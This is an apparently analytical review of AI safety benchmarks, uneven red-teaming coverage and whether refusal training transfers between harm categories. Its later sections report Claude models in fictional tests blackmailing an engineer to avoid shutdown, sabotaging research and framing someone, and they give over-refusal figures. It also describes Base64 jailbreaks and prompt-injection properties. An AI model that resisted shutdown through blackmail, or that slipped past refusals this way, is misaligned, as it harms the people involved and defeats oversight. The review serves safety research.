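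In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and asked whether each could reveal a harm that its designers had not listed. Of these, 170 test only for known risks, using triggers fixed in advance, such as a set of familiar jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of risk, for instance by generating jailbreaks automatically. Five cover problems that researchers understand from other fields but that safety tests usually overlook, such as models performing worse on unfamiliar data.

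Only two studies look for behaviour that nobody had predicted. In one, language models wrote the test questions, and in the other, several AI agents interacted while researchers watched for unexpected results.

This is weak evidence about the balance between harms. A benchmark that covered all 314 of Zeng and colleagues' risks, with an equal number of prompts for each, would still count among the 170 because its designers had fixed the list. The finding matters because adding more prompts to such a benchmark won't reveal a harm that is missing from its list. Users may not know what is missing, either. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with an explicit account of the risks they leave out.

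The review covers work on fairness and privacy as well as harmful requests, so it describes safety testing in a broad sense. The team stopped adding benchmarks once new ones showed no new patterns, and it treats its exact counts as indicative. The difference between 170 and 2 is large enough that many sorting mistakes would not erase it.

AI agents, models that can take actions such as running programs or sending email, have their own benchmarks. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) checked 40 of these benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, against a list of ten risks. They recorded which risks each benchmark was explicitly designed to test and which it only touched on.

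Nine benchmarks were designed to test the risks of several agents interacting, and seven to test attacks on an agent's memory. Autonomy and privacy had six each. Tool misuse had five, as did prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. Four were designed to test direct misuse, four to test whether agents pursue a goal in unintended ways, and three to test harm to the agent's surroundings. None was designed to test robustness, meaning whether an agent behaves safely and consistently when small details change, although seven touched on it.

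By these counts, coverage is surprisingly even. The benchmarks cover nine of the ten risks as a main target, and the effective number of categories is about 8.6. If counts were enough to measure neglect, agent testing would neglect few harms apart from robustness.

Li and colleagues argue that the counts overstate how thoroughly the benchmarks test each risk. All nine benchmarks for interacting agents run in simplified environments and give the agents a limited set of tools. The six devoted solely to memory all test deliberate attacks. None of these six checks whether an agent forgets a safety instruction when it summarises a long conversation to save space, which can happen without an attacker.

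The first author sorted the entries, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates reliability, since the models were reviewing existing labels. The finding that robustness has no benchmark also depends on a strict rule that excludes the seven benchmarks that touch on it.

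Gaps in coverage would matter less if a model that did well on one risk usually did well on the others. Li and colleagues tested this by running 12 models on four benchmarks covering misuse, prompt injection and the pursuit of goals by improper means. They found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe model on harmful tasks but the safest on one of the two prompt-injection benchmarks. But ten of the 12 models scored zero on the other prompt-injection benchmark, so it was almost useless for ranking them. The results are good evidence that a model's safety rank can change from one risk to another, but not that ranks on different risks are unrelated.

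Benchmarks can have gaps even in their coverage of a single kind of attack. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), Chang, Nikolić and colleagues described prompt injections by nine properties, each with two possible values. For example, the planted instruction may be visible to the user or hidden, and its effect may end with the task or persist in the agent's memory. They classified the attacks in nine benchmarks by these properties, then checked which pairs of values occurred together.

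Nine properties make 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, for a total of 144. The nine benchmarks together left 19 of these (13%) untested, mostly among rarer kinds of attack. Of the 36 combinations in which both values were the less common type, 15 were untested, compared with four of the other 108.

Chang and colleagues chose the nine benchmarks for their variety and included several that specialise in unusual attacks, so a developer who relies on only one or two would probably leave more combinations untested than the nine do together. Chang and colleagues also found that a large benchmark can consist of many versions of a few attacks. Similarly, HarmBench has more prompts than HEx-PHI but fewer categories.

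A dataset might include requests for fraud and requests in Tamil, but no requests for fraud in Tamil. A count by harm category alone would not show this gap. Xie and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by rewriting each of their 440 prompts in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and five other languages. They acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test prompts that involve several harms at once.

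### Benchmarks and the EU's list of risks

The largest audit, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), produced the most alarming numbers, which are easy to misread. It examined whether common benchmarks could help developers comply with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists what developers of the most powerful models should assess. The researchers took 13 capabilities from it, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine tendencies, such as discriminating against groups of people.

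They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which of the 22 items each question tested. A question could count towards several items or none. These are some of the results:

| Item | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making things up ("hallucination") | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Carrying out cyberattacks | 31 |
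| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The benchmarks address 17 of the 22 items (77%), but the effective number of categories, calculated from the full list of counts, is only about 3.7.

Most of the six benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, so their coverage does not show that nobody tests whether models can replicate themselves or evade oversight. MMLU supplies 59% of the questions, taken from academic and professional exams in 57 subjects. Exams in subjects such as history or accounting are unlikely to cover self-replication. Another 30% come from BBQ, a test of social bias, which accounts for nearly all the questions on discrimination.

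Even the large counts overstate how well the benchmarks cover a harm. Most of the questions on hallucination are ordinary MMLU exam questions, which the judge model counted because a wrong answer would be a false statement. Prandi and colleagues call this coverage shallow and contrast it with the 738 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common misconceptions.

The choice of benchmarks also explains some of the gaps. From the tests that five large developers mentioned in their public documents, the researchers selected those that seemed relevant to the EU's list. They left out tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although they found in their survey that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. Including these tests might have raised the count for biological threats well above 17.

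Tests of the missing capabilities do exist. Li and colleagues list six agent benchmarks on autonomy and control. One of them, RepliBench, has 86 tasks that test whether an agent could copy itself to other computers. Another, AgentMisalignment, tests whether agents avoid oversight or resist being shut down.

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety benchmarks exist and that companies commission confidential evaluations from outside specialists. They argue that the benchmarks developers most often cite in public can't by themselves show compliance with the law. The audit supports that conclusion well, but it is much weaker evidence that attackers neglect certain harms, because almost none of its questions are attacks.

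### What the counts miss

What counts as a gap depends on how the taxonomy divides harms. In the example of 100 prompts, suppose the auditor replaces consumer fraud with three categories (fake reviews, fake invoices and fake lotteries) and finds 20 prompts in each. The prompts haven't changed, but the effective number of categories rises from 2.9 out of 4 to 5.6 out of 6, so the dataset looks almost perfectly balanced.

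Real taxonomies also divide some harms more finely than others. Xie and colleagues treat physical and psychological self-harm as one category but divide abusive language into five, including personal insults, insults to social groups and threats. Dividing self-harm more finely and merging the insult categories would change the gaps, even with the same prompts.

A gap can also be harmless. Twenty of Xie and colleagues' 44 categories cover topics that developers disagree about or advice that a model may not be qualified to give. Their examples include a tweet promoting Christianity and a lease for a house in New Jersey. A developer that wants its model to help with both has little reason to collect attack prompts for such requests, and training the model to refuse them would cause over-refusal.

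The opposite mistake, leaving a harm out of the taxonomy, is harder to notice. Zeng and colleagues used only rules from the European Union, the United States and China, and warn that this probably gives too little weight to risks that matter more elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that no agent benchmark systematically tests how safety judgments vary between cultures or languages.

Broad labels can also hide differences between prompts. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate groups, such as planning a real attack and acting out a fictional one. A dataset could have hundreds of prompts under that label, nearly all of them about acting out fictional attacks.

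The labels may also be wrong or too simple. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 put each prompt in a single category. One prompt in their finished benchmark asks how to break into a house and steal passwords and financial records from a laptop. It is labeled a property crime, but it could equally test privacy. If many prompts overlap like this, a category may be better covered than its count suggests.

Prandi and colleagues let questions belong to several categories and compared their judge model's labels with those of human experts on 597 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The judge model identified only 76% of the capabilities that the experts had marked.

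Correcting for an error rate of that size could not raise the count of weapons questions from 17 to thousands. But the check is weak evidence about the rarest categories. If the judge model's counts are roughly right, the sample of 597 questions probably contained none about these weapons, so the experts could not tell whether the model recognised such questions.

The most serious omission from these audits is private data. They all examine material that researchers can obtain, but developers test and train their models partly on prompts that they never publish. Judging attention by public counts alone can even give the reverse of the true picture. The six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined contain only 48 questions on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats combined, yet developers' safety frameworks concentrate red-teaming on these areas.

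Public datasets may still influence developers, who have a reason to reduce failures on benchmarks that outsiders will run. Some developers may also train on the prompts directly, and Xie and colleagues worry that developers could accidentally train on theirs. The six audits show that public attention is uneven, but none traces prompts from a public dataset into a released model's safety training, so they don't establish whether developers' training data inherit that unevenness.

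Finally, it isn't obvious that every harm should have the same number of prompts. Xie and colleagues gave each category ten because they argued that failures in neglected categories can be just as severe. That is a reasonable way to stop fraud from dominating an average, but ten prompts give only an imprecise result for each category. A model that complied with a quarter of all self-harm requests would still have about a 6% chance of refusing all ten.

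Some harms warrant more prompts than others for reasons besides severity. Fraud probably takes more forms than cruelty to animals, so it needs more prompts to cover them. Users also ask about some harms far more often than others, and Yu and colleagues propose adjusting test results for this.

The right balance for training data may be different again, because the effect of having too few self-harm examples depends on how much training on other harms transfers to self-harm.

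## Whether refusal training carries over to harms it did not cover

A shortage of self-harm examples does less damage if refusal training on other harms carries over to self-harm. If none of it carried over, the model would stay about as unsafe on self-harm as it was before safety training.

### A simple model of transfer

A short formula shows how much depends on this. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that before safety training a model fulfils the same share of harmful requests, *f*₀, in every category. After training, its failure rate in category *i* is

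*f*ᵢ = *f*₀ × exp(−Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *n*ⱼ)

Here *n*ⱼ is the developer's training effort on category *j*, and *T*ᵢⱼ is the transfer from category *j* to category *i*. Σⱼ means the sum of the contributions from all categories, and exp means *e* raised to the power in brackets. Effort on a category counts in full towards that category, so *T*ᵢᵢ is 1.

Take a model that starts with a failure rate of 60%. Its developer puts three units of effort into consumer fraud and none into cheating at school. The failure rate for fraud falls to 0.6 × *e*⁻³, or 3%. The rate for cheating depends on the transfer from fraud:

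| Transfer from fraud to cheating | Failure rate for cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 1 | 3% |

If the developer instead spends 1.5 units on each category, and transfer is equal in both directions, both failure rates are 10% when transfer is 0.2 and 4% when it is 0.8. How the developer divides the effort therefore hardly matters when transfer is strong, but when it is weak, working only on fraud leaves cheating with a failure rate eleven times that of fraud.

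The formula also gives a rough way to estimate transfer from an experiment. The estimate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the failure rate fell in the untrained category, divided by the same logarithm for the trained category. In the example with weak transfer, the failure rate for fraud fell by a factor of 20, which has a logarithm of 3.0. The rate for cheating fell from 60% to 33%, a factor of about 1.8, which has a logarithm of 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by 3.0 gives back the transfer of 0.2.

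The formula simplifies real training. Categories start from different failure rates, and the first training examples of a harm probably help more than the ten-thousandth. The formula also has no term for over-refusal, which is a serious omission because a model that learned to refuse every request would appear to have perfect transfer.

### Mismatched generalisation

In an influential 2023 paper, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt argued that we should expect gaps in safety training because pretraining covers far more material. A model therefore acquires abilities that its safety training never covers, a problem they called mismatched generalisation. Their best-known example was Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 in pretraining, and it would answer harmful requests in Base64 that it refused in plain English.

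Base64 makes the form of a request unfamiliar, but the same reasoning could apply to unfamiliar harms, since pretraining also covers many more kinds of wrongdoing than any safety dataset. It is less clear that the gap would be as wide. A Base64 string looks nothing like an English sentence, whereas a request for fake reviews and a request for someone else's homework both involve deceiving a third person, and a model might detect that similarity.

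### Leaving a category out of training

The direct test is to leave a whole category of harm out of safety training and then measure the failure rate there. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) includes an early version of this test. Its method changes the model to divert the internal activity that leads to a harmful answer, which makes the answer break down. It does not teach the model to write refusals.

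The researchers split their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and attacked every model with prompts from all six. Each model resisted attacks in its own category well. Training on a broad category, "harmful and illegal activities", carried over to the other categories better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

The advantage of the broad category is hard to interpret because "illegal activities" can include fraud, theft and hacking. A model trained on it may already have seen examples close to those in the other categories, so some of the apparent transfer between harms may come from direct training on similar examples.

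Researchers often report a weaker kind of generalisation, in which a method also works on a new test of the same problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods for ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent worked on one problem at a time, with about half an hour of training per attempt on a single GPU. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

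This is good evidence that a repair can work beyond the test used to develop it, but it doesn't show that a repair for deception also reduces flattery. The agents also needed public benchmarks to improve against, so a harm without a public benchmark would benefit only if repairs carried over from other problems.

### Training on political persuasion alone

A more recent experiment comes closer to testing transfer between harms, although that was not its main purpose. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach a model a narrow rule. For example, a civics tutor might need to answer factual questions about an election but refuse to write propaganda about it. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation, then tested it on other harms.

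A program generated the prompts by dividing politics into subtopics, choosing specific points within each, and writing requests in the voices of 38 invented personas. The researchers then added an instruction to refuse, and Qwen wrote the refusals. A judge model called WildGuard checked that each answer was a refusal, and the researchers trained Qwen on the ones it accepted.

After four passes through the data, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%. On three broad benchmarks of harmful requests (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak), the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. Judging by these results alone, training a model to refuse one kind of harm might also make it refuse nearly all the others.

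But over-refusal rose from 2% to 74% on the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark. These are harmless requests that contain words or topics associated with harm. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example.

The drop in unsafe answers could come from genuine transfer or from blanket caution. Suppose the model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Genuine transfer makes the scores more accurate, so requests for malware score higher but harmless questions about frozen programs don't. Blanket caution lowers the threshold and leaves the scores unchanged. Since both reduce unsafe answers, results from a benchmark made up only of harmful prompts can't show which one occurred.

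The effect is suspiciously large. If every political prompt that the model didn't refuse counts as a failure, the failure rate on politics fell from about 91% to 15%, while the rate on the broad benchmarks fell by a factor of nearly 190. By the rough method above, transfer comes to about 2.9, which would mean that training on politics protected the model almost three times as well against other harms as against political manipulation.

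That is possible. Qwen already gave safe answers to about three-quarters of the prompts in the broad benchmarks, so it may have needed only a small change there, whereas it had rarely refused political persuasion. But a lower threshold would have the same effect, and it would also explain the 74%.

One way to separate the two is to add harmless examples to the training, which should push the threshold back up, and see how much of the safety gain survives. López-Ávila and colleagues didn't set up a clean comparison for this purpose, but several of their runs bear on it:

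| Training of Qwen3-8B | Refusal of harmful political prompts | Unsafe answers on broad benchmarks | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Political refusals only, 4 passes | 84.8% | 0.14% | 74.0% |
| Political refusals and general harmless examples, 12 passes | 79.5% | 18.5% | 13.2% |
| The same, plus harmless political questions | 82.8% | 18.2% | 13.2% |

When the training data included harmless examples, the model still refused most requests for political manipulation, but its rate of unsafe answers on other kinds of harm was 18.5%, not far below the original rate. The same method now gives a transfer estimate of about 0.24, close to the weak case in the illustration. That estimate may still be too high, since over-refusal remained well above its original 2%.

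The comparison has weaknesses. The runs differ in the number of training passes and in how the researchers filled gaps in the refusal data, as well as in the harmless examples. Longer training alone often reduced over-refusal and increased unsafe answers. The harmless examples might also remove some genuine transfer along with the blanket caution. The broad benchmarks also partly overlap with politics. HarmBench's misinformation category includes propaganda and stories about election fraud, according to *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*.

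Still, a result from ThinkSafe, the method López-Ávila and colleagues built on, supports the same conclusion. Its developers trained the same model on a general mix of harmful prompts instead of politics alone. Their published rates of unsafe answers on the three benchmarks average 5.6%, with over-refusal of only 1.2%. The model trained directly on many harms was safer than the one from the politics run with harmless examples, and it refused far fewer harmless prompts. The two teams may have used different subsets of the prompts and different settings, but their models scored almost the same before this training (25.96% and 26.26%), so the tests are probably comparable.

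### Learning where the boundary lies

To make refusals more precise, López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one is a request to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. Many people would not call the second request harmful, and the researchers accept that the boundary must be set for each deployment.

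They then tested the model on 1,539 pairs that it had not trained on. One version, trained without the harmless halves, refused 91.88% of the harmful prompts but also 32.94% of the harmless ones. Adding about 5,000 harmless halves to the training cut refusals of harmless prompts to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell only slightly, to 87.72%.

Adding harmless political questions reduced over-refusal only within politics. In the last two rows of the table above, refusals of the harmless halves of the political pairs fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, while over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2% and the rate of unsafe answers barely changed. A second model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern. Its refusals of the harmless halves fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%.

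This seems to me the most informative result about transfer. The model's refusals spread from politics to everything else, but its ability to tell harmful political requests from harmless ones did not help it make that distinction on other topics.

Other harmless data did reduce over-refusal on XSTest, but usually with some loss of safety. When the researchers replaced harmless answers from another dataset with answers Qwen had written itself, over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest rise in unsafe answers. They also wrote 11,955 harmless prompts that only sound dangerous because they contain figures of speech or words with two meanings, and these cut over-refusal sharply. The paper is inconsistent about their effect on safety. Unsafe answers fell according to the main text, but rose from near zero according to a figure caption.

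The experiment also revealed a gap in training data unrelated to attackers' attention. When Qwen was told to refuse and had only one attempt per prompt, it failed to write a refusal for 8,009 prompts, or 19.88%. The usual procedure would drop those prompts, even though they may be the ones the model most needs to train on. A developer could therefore probe a harm thoroughly and still have few training examples of its hardest cases.

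López-Ávila and colleagues tried two fixes. In the first, they gave the model up to four rounds of attempts with stronger instructions, which left only 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal. In the second, they attached a refusal from a different prompt, provided it was general enough to fit. Both fixes keep the difficult prompts in the training data, but the researchers don't claim that either one produces a better final model than the other.

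These results all concern one topic and mostly one small model. Repeating some runs with a different random seed changed over-refusal by up to 8 percentage points and unsafe answers by up to 2.3. This variation is too small to explain the jump to 74% or the difference between 0.14% and 18.5%, but the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

Experiments on models' internals provide a different kind of evidence. If one mechanism produced every kind of harmful answer, training that weakened it for fraud should also weaken it for harassment.

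Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for such a mechanism by deleting parameters and checking what the model could no longer do. They collected answers to harmful prompts from a jailbroken version of each model. For every parameter, they estimated how much harder it would be for the model to produce those answers if that parameter were set to zero. The estimate is the parameter's value multiplied by the gradient of the loss, which measures how the model's error on the answers changes as the parameter changes.

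They set the highest-scoring parameters to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This changed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Jailbreaks then produced far fewer harmful answers. Most other abilities survived, though instruction following declined the most.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different harms share parameters by choosing parameters using one category of harm and measuring how deleting them affected another. They excluded prompts that belonged to both categories, so when they tested malware parameters on privacy, for instance, the malware prompts did not include requests for malware that steals personal data. Deleting the parameters for malware substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and almost every other pairing gave a similar result. The parameters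 for different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions.

General caution could be an explanation here too, because the altered models refused harmless requests more often, including questions about personal finance. But the researchers disabled the models' ability to refuse before comparing kinds of harm, and the altered models then often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. They had become more reluctant and had also lost some of their ability to produce harmful answers.

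A shared mechanism makes broad transfer possible, but ordinary refusal training may not achieve it. Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training mostly blocks access to a harmful ability without removing it. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers even after the deletions, so the knowledge was still there. The block can be weaker for one category of harm even if all categories share the same underlying mechanism, and released models do seem to have such weaknesses. Grok 3, for example, scored above 90 in two safety categories but below 70 in three others in *aiXamine* (2026), which likens current safety training to overfitting.

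How much a model separates harmful answers from its other abilities may depend on the kind of training. Orgad and colleagues found it harder to remove harmful answers without damaging other abilities in models that had only been pretrained. They also compared versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from successive stages of training. When they disabled refusal, most of the separation disappeared in the version produced by supervised fine-tuning, but some remained after preference training. They caution that this is not a controlled experiment, since each later version had also had more training.

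### What signals for particular harms add

To refuse a harmful request, a model must first detect that it is harmful. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* separates the part of the model's harm signal that all harms share from the part specific to each kind of harm. The paper covers 11 categories in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

For each category, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in intent, such as a plan for secretly growing cannabis indoors and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They recorded the model's internal activity at the last word or word fragment of each prompt, then subtracted the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. This gave them a vector, or list of numbers, for each category. They made a vector for harm in general the same way, using a mixture of all the categories.

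They then removed the general part from each category's vector. If *v* is the category's vector and *g* is the general one, rescaled to length 1, the remainder is

*r* = *v* − (*v* · *g*) *g*

Suppose the general vector points east and the fraud vector runs four steps east and three steps north. Subtracting the eastward part leaves three steps north, which is the signal specific to fraud.

To find out what the remainders do, the researchers added them to each model's internal activity while it read harmless instructions. They asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and separately checked whether it refused. The remainder for hate, harassment and violence and the one for adult content made harmless instructions seem harmful most often in all three models. The remainders for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. Those for fraud, malware,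 economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had weak or near-zero effects.

The order of the categories was very similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. For refusals the correlations were lower, from 0.59 to 0.80. Within a single model, a larger effect on harm judgments did not always mean more refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate and harassment raised the share of harmless instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but triggered refusals 1.0% of the time, while the remainder for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points and triggered refusals 7.1% of the time.

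Uneven safety can therefore arise in at least two ways. First, training on fraud could strengthen the general harm signal and so help with hate speech, but it would probably do less for the part of the hate speech signal that fraud doesn't share. Second, a model could detect a harm well but have little training that connects detection to refusal.

But the two kinds of signal are less independent than the subtraction makes them look. When the researchers added a remainder at one layer of the network, the general harm signal usually grew stronger in later layers, so training on one category could indirectly affect others.

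These results might help explain the political experiment. If political requests carry hardly any harm signal of their own, a model that learns to refuse them may have to become more sensitive to harm in general, which would look like blanket caution. This is a guess, because the experiments used different models, and the researchers tested the remainders by adding them to the models' activity on harmless prompts, not by leaving a category out of safety training.

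### Training that teaches reasons

Transfer seems to depend on which two harms are involved, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that it also depends heavily on what the training examples contain. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure that the company's safety training had missed. In fictional test scenarios, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime.

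Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats with a user, but in the tests the model acted by itself, with access to tools such as email. The training had covered a wide range of topics but not this setting, and the researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that misbehave. This is close to the mismatch that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described.

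The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4, measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads:

| Extra training | Approximate size | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
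| A larger set of these | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Examples of good behaviour in nearly identical situations helped surprisingly little, but examples that also explained the behaviour helped much more. Conversations in which the model gave advice were about as effective as the largest set of scenarios, with a small fraction of the data, even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma and the model used no tools.

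The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

Another drawback of training on scenarios like the tests was that it lowered the score on those tests but not on separate automated audits of the model's behaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the audits overall. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, which the original tests alone would not have revealed.

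The effects of two other training methods also carried over. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats gave a small but significant improvement, even though the model didn't need the tools.

Blanket caution is a less likely explanation here than in the political experiment, because the advice consisted of thoughtful answers to difficult questions, not refusals. If the same approach works for harmful requests, training a model on the reasons for refusing a given set of attacks could make its refusals carry over better to other harms, and uneven red-teaming attention would matter less.

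More recent experience at Anthropic has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training can carry over a long way, since Lindsey describes what often happens in practice.

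It's also uncertain how far results about a model's own misconduct apply to harmful requests from users. In a related study, Orgad and colleagues examined how models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, come to misbehave broadly. Deleting the parameters behind harmful answers did not reduce this broad misbehavior, but deleting a different small set did. If blackmail in a test scenario likewise depends on different parameters than phishing emails do, a training method that carries over well for one may not for the other.

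## How refusal differs by harm category in tested models

If safety training carries over only partly from one harm to another, finished models should refuse some kinds of harmful request much more reliably than others. Every category profile measured since 2024 shows these gaps. Their size is harder to determine because it depends on the prompts, the judge model and what the testers count as a failure.

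### The picture in 2024

Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on their 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. A judge model counted a request as fulfilled if the answer gave substantial help, even if it opened with an apology or a warning.

Models refused most often when the request involved harassment, child-related crimes or sexual crimes, with average failure rates of 9% to 11%. They refused least often when asked for legal advice. Most models gave it freely, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every such request. In eight of the 44 categories, models fulfilled at least half of the requests on average.

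Differences between models were just as large. Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 fulfilled fewer than 10% of all requests, GPT-4o fulfilled 30%, and eight models, including several from Mistral, fulfilled more than half. In 41 of the 44 categories, at least one model refused all ten requests, so developers could already train a model to refuse requests in almost any of these categories. Newer versions didn't always refuse more requests. The share of requests fulfilled fell from 33% for Google's Gemini Pro to 7% for Gemini 1.5, but rose from 12% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 35% for the Llama 3 model of the same size.

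Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models on 5,694 prompts based on their list of 314 risks. The two teams share several members but used different prompts and judges. Overall refusal rates ranged from 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 15% for DBRX Instruct, an open-weight model. Models refused requests for hate speech most consistently and requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine, law and finance least. Even the Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of those advice requests.

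Political persuasion and automated decision-making also had low refusal rates. In one decision-making prompt, the model plays a bank's assistant and must decide whether a client with a given income and credit score can borrow $50,000. Most models made such decisions without warning against relying on them for a real application.

Refusal also varied within categories. Nearly all models refused to write hate speech about people's age, but many wrote it about people's genetic information or occupation. In the self-harm category, models refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. These within-category results are based on about 18 prompts per risk.

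A third benchmark from that year found narrow weak spots in models that otherwise looked safe. Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *ALERT*, tested ten models on about 15,000 prompts in 32 categories. They took many of the prompts from the attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers had written, and used templates to bring every category up to at least 100. These are some of the failure rates:

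| Model | All categories | Cannabis | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.8% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Mixtral | 1.8% | 27.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.1% | 19.1% | 6.5% |
| Vicuna | 4.3% | 31.9% | 10.8% |

GPT-4 failed on cannabis prompts more than 20 times as often as overall, and a single category for all drugs would have partly hidden this. But cannabis is legal in several countries, and Tedeschi and colleagues say that a low score there may be acceptable. A low score on legal advice may be acceptable too. The most conspicuous weaknesses of 2024 were mostly in categories where a reasonable developer might want the model to help.

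### Profiles from 2025 and 2026

The widest recent comparison, *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), tested 20 commercial models with Aymara AI, a product of Contreras's own company that both wrote the prompts and scored the answers. The models gave safe answers 95.7% of the time on misinformation, 91.8% on malicious uses such as phishing, and 91.1% on hate speech. The rates were much lower for sexually explicit content (60.0%), unqualified professional advice (53.8%), and privacy and impersonation (24.3%). Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best average, 86.2%, but scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation, where no other model scored higher.

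The categories at either end of the 71-percentage-point gap measure different things. Many of the misinformation prompts ask questions such as whether 5G spreads COVID-19, and a model passes by correctly answering no, which takes knowledge more than refusal. The models refused only 1.7% of all the prompts. The privacy policy, by contrast, forbids writing anything falsely attributed to a real person, though Contreras points out that developers may allow this as satire.

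A smaller test is more useful for comparing older and newer models because all of them received the same prompts. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how models phrase their refusals, but they also recorded how often models refused in each of 14 categories, using 200 prompts with at least ten per category. Across all models, the share of requests not carried out even in part was 95% for violent crimes, 92% for sex-related crimes, 91% for suicide and self-harm, and 47% for specialised advice.

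This table shows the highest and lowest rates for some of the models. The last column leaves out specialised advice, since developers may not want models to refuse it.

| Model | Highest category | Lowest category | Lowest without specialised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% (specialised advice) | 42% (defamation) |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 50% (specialised advice) | 80% (privacy, sexual content) |
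| GPT-5.3 | 100% | 50% (specialised advice) | 80% (privacy, code abuse) |
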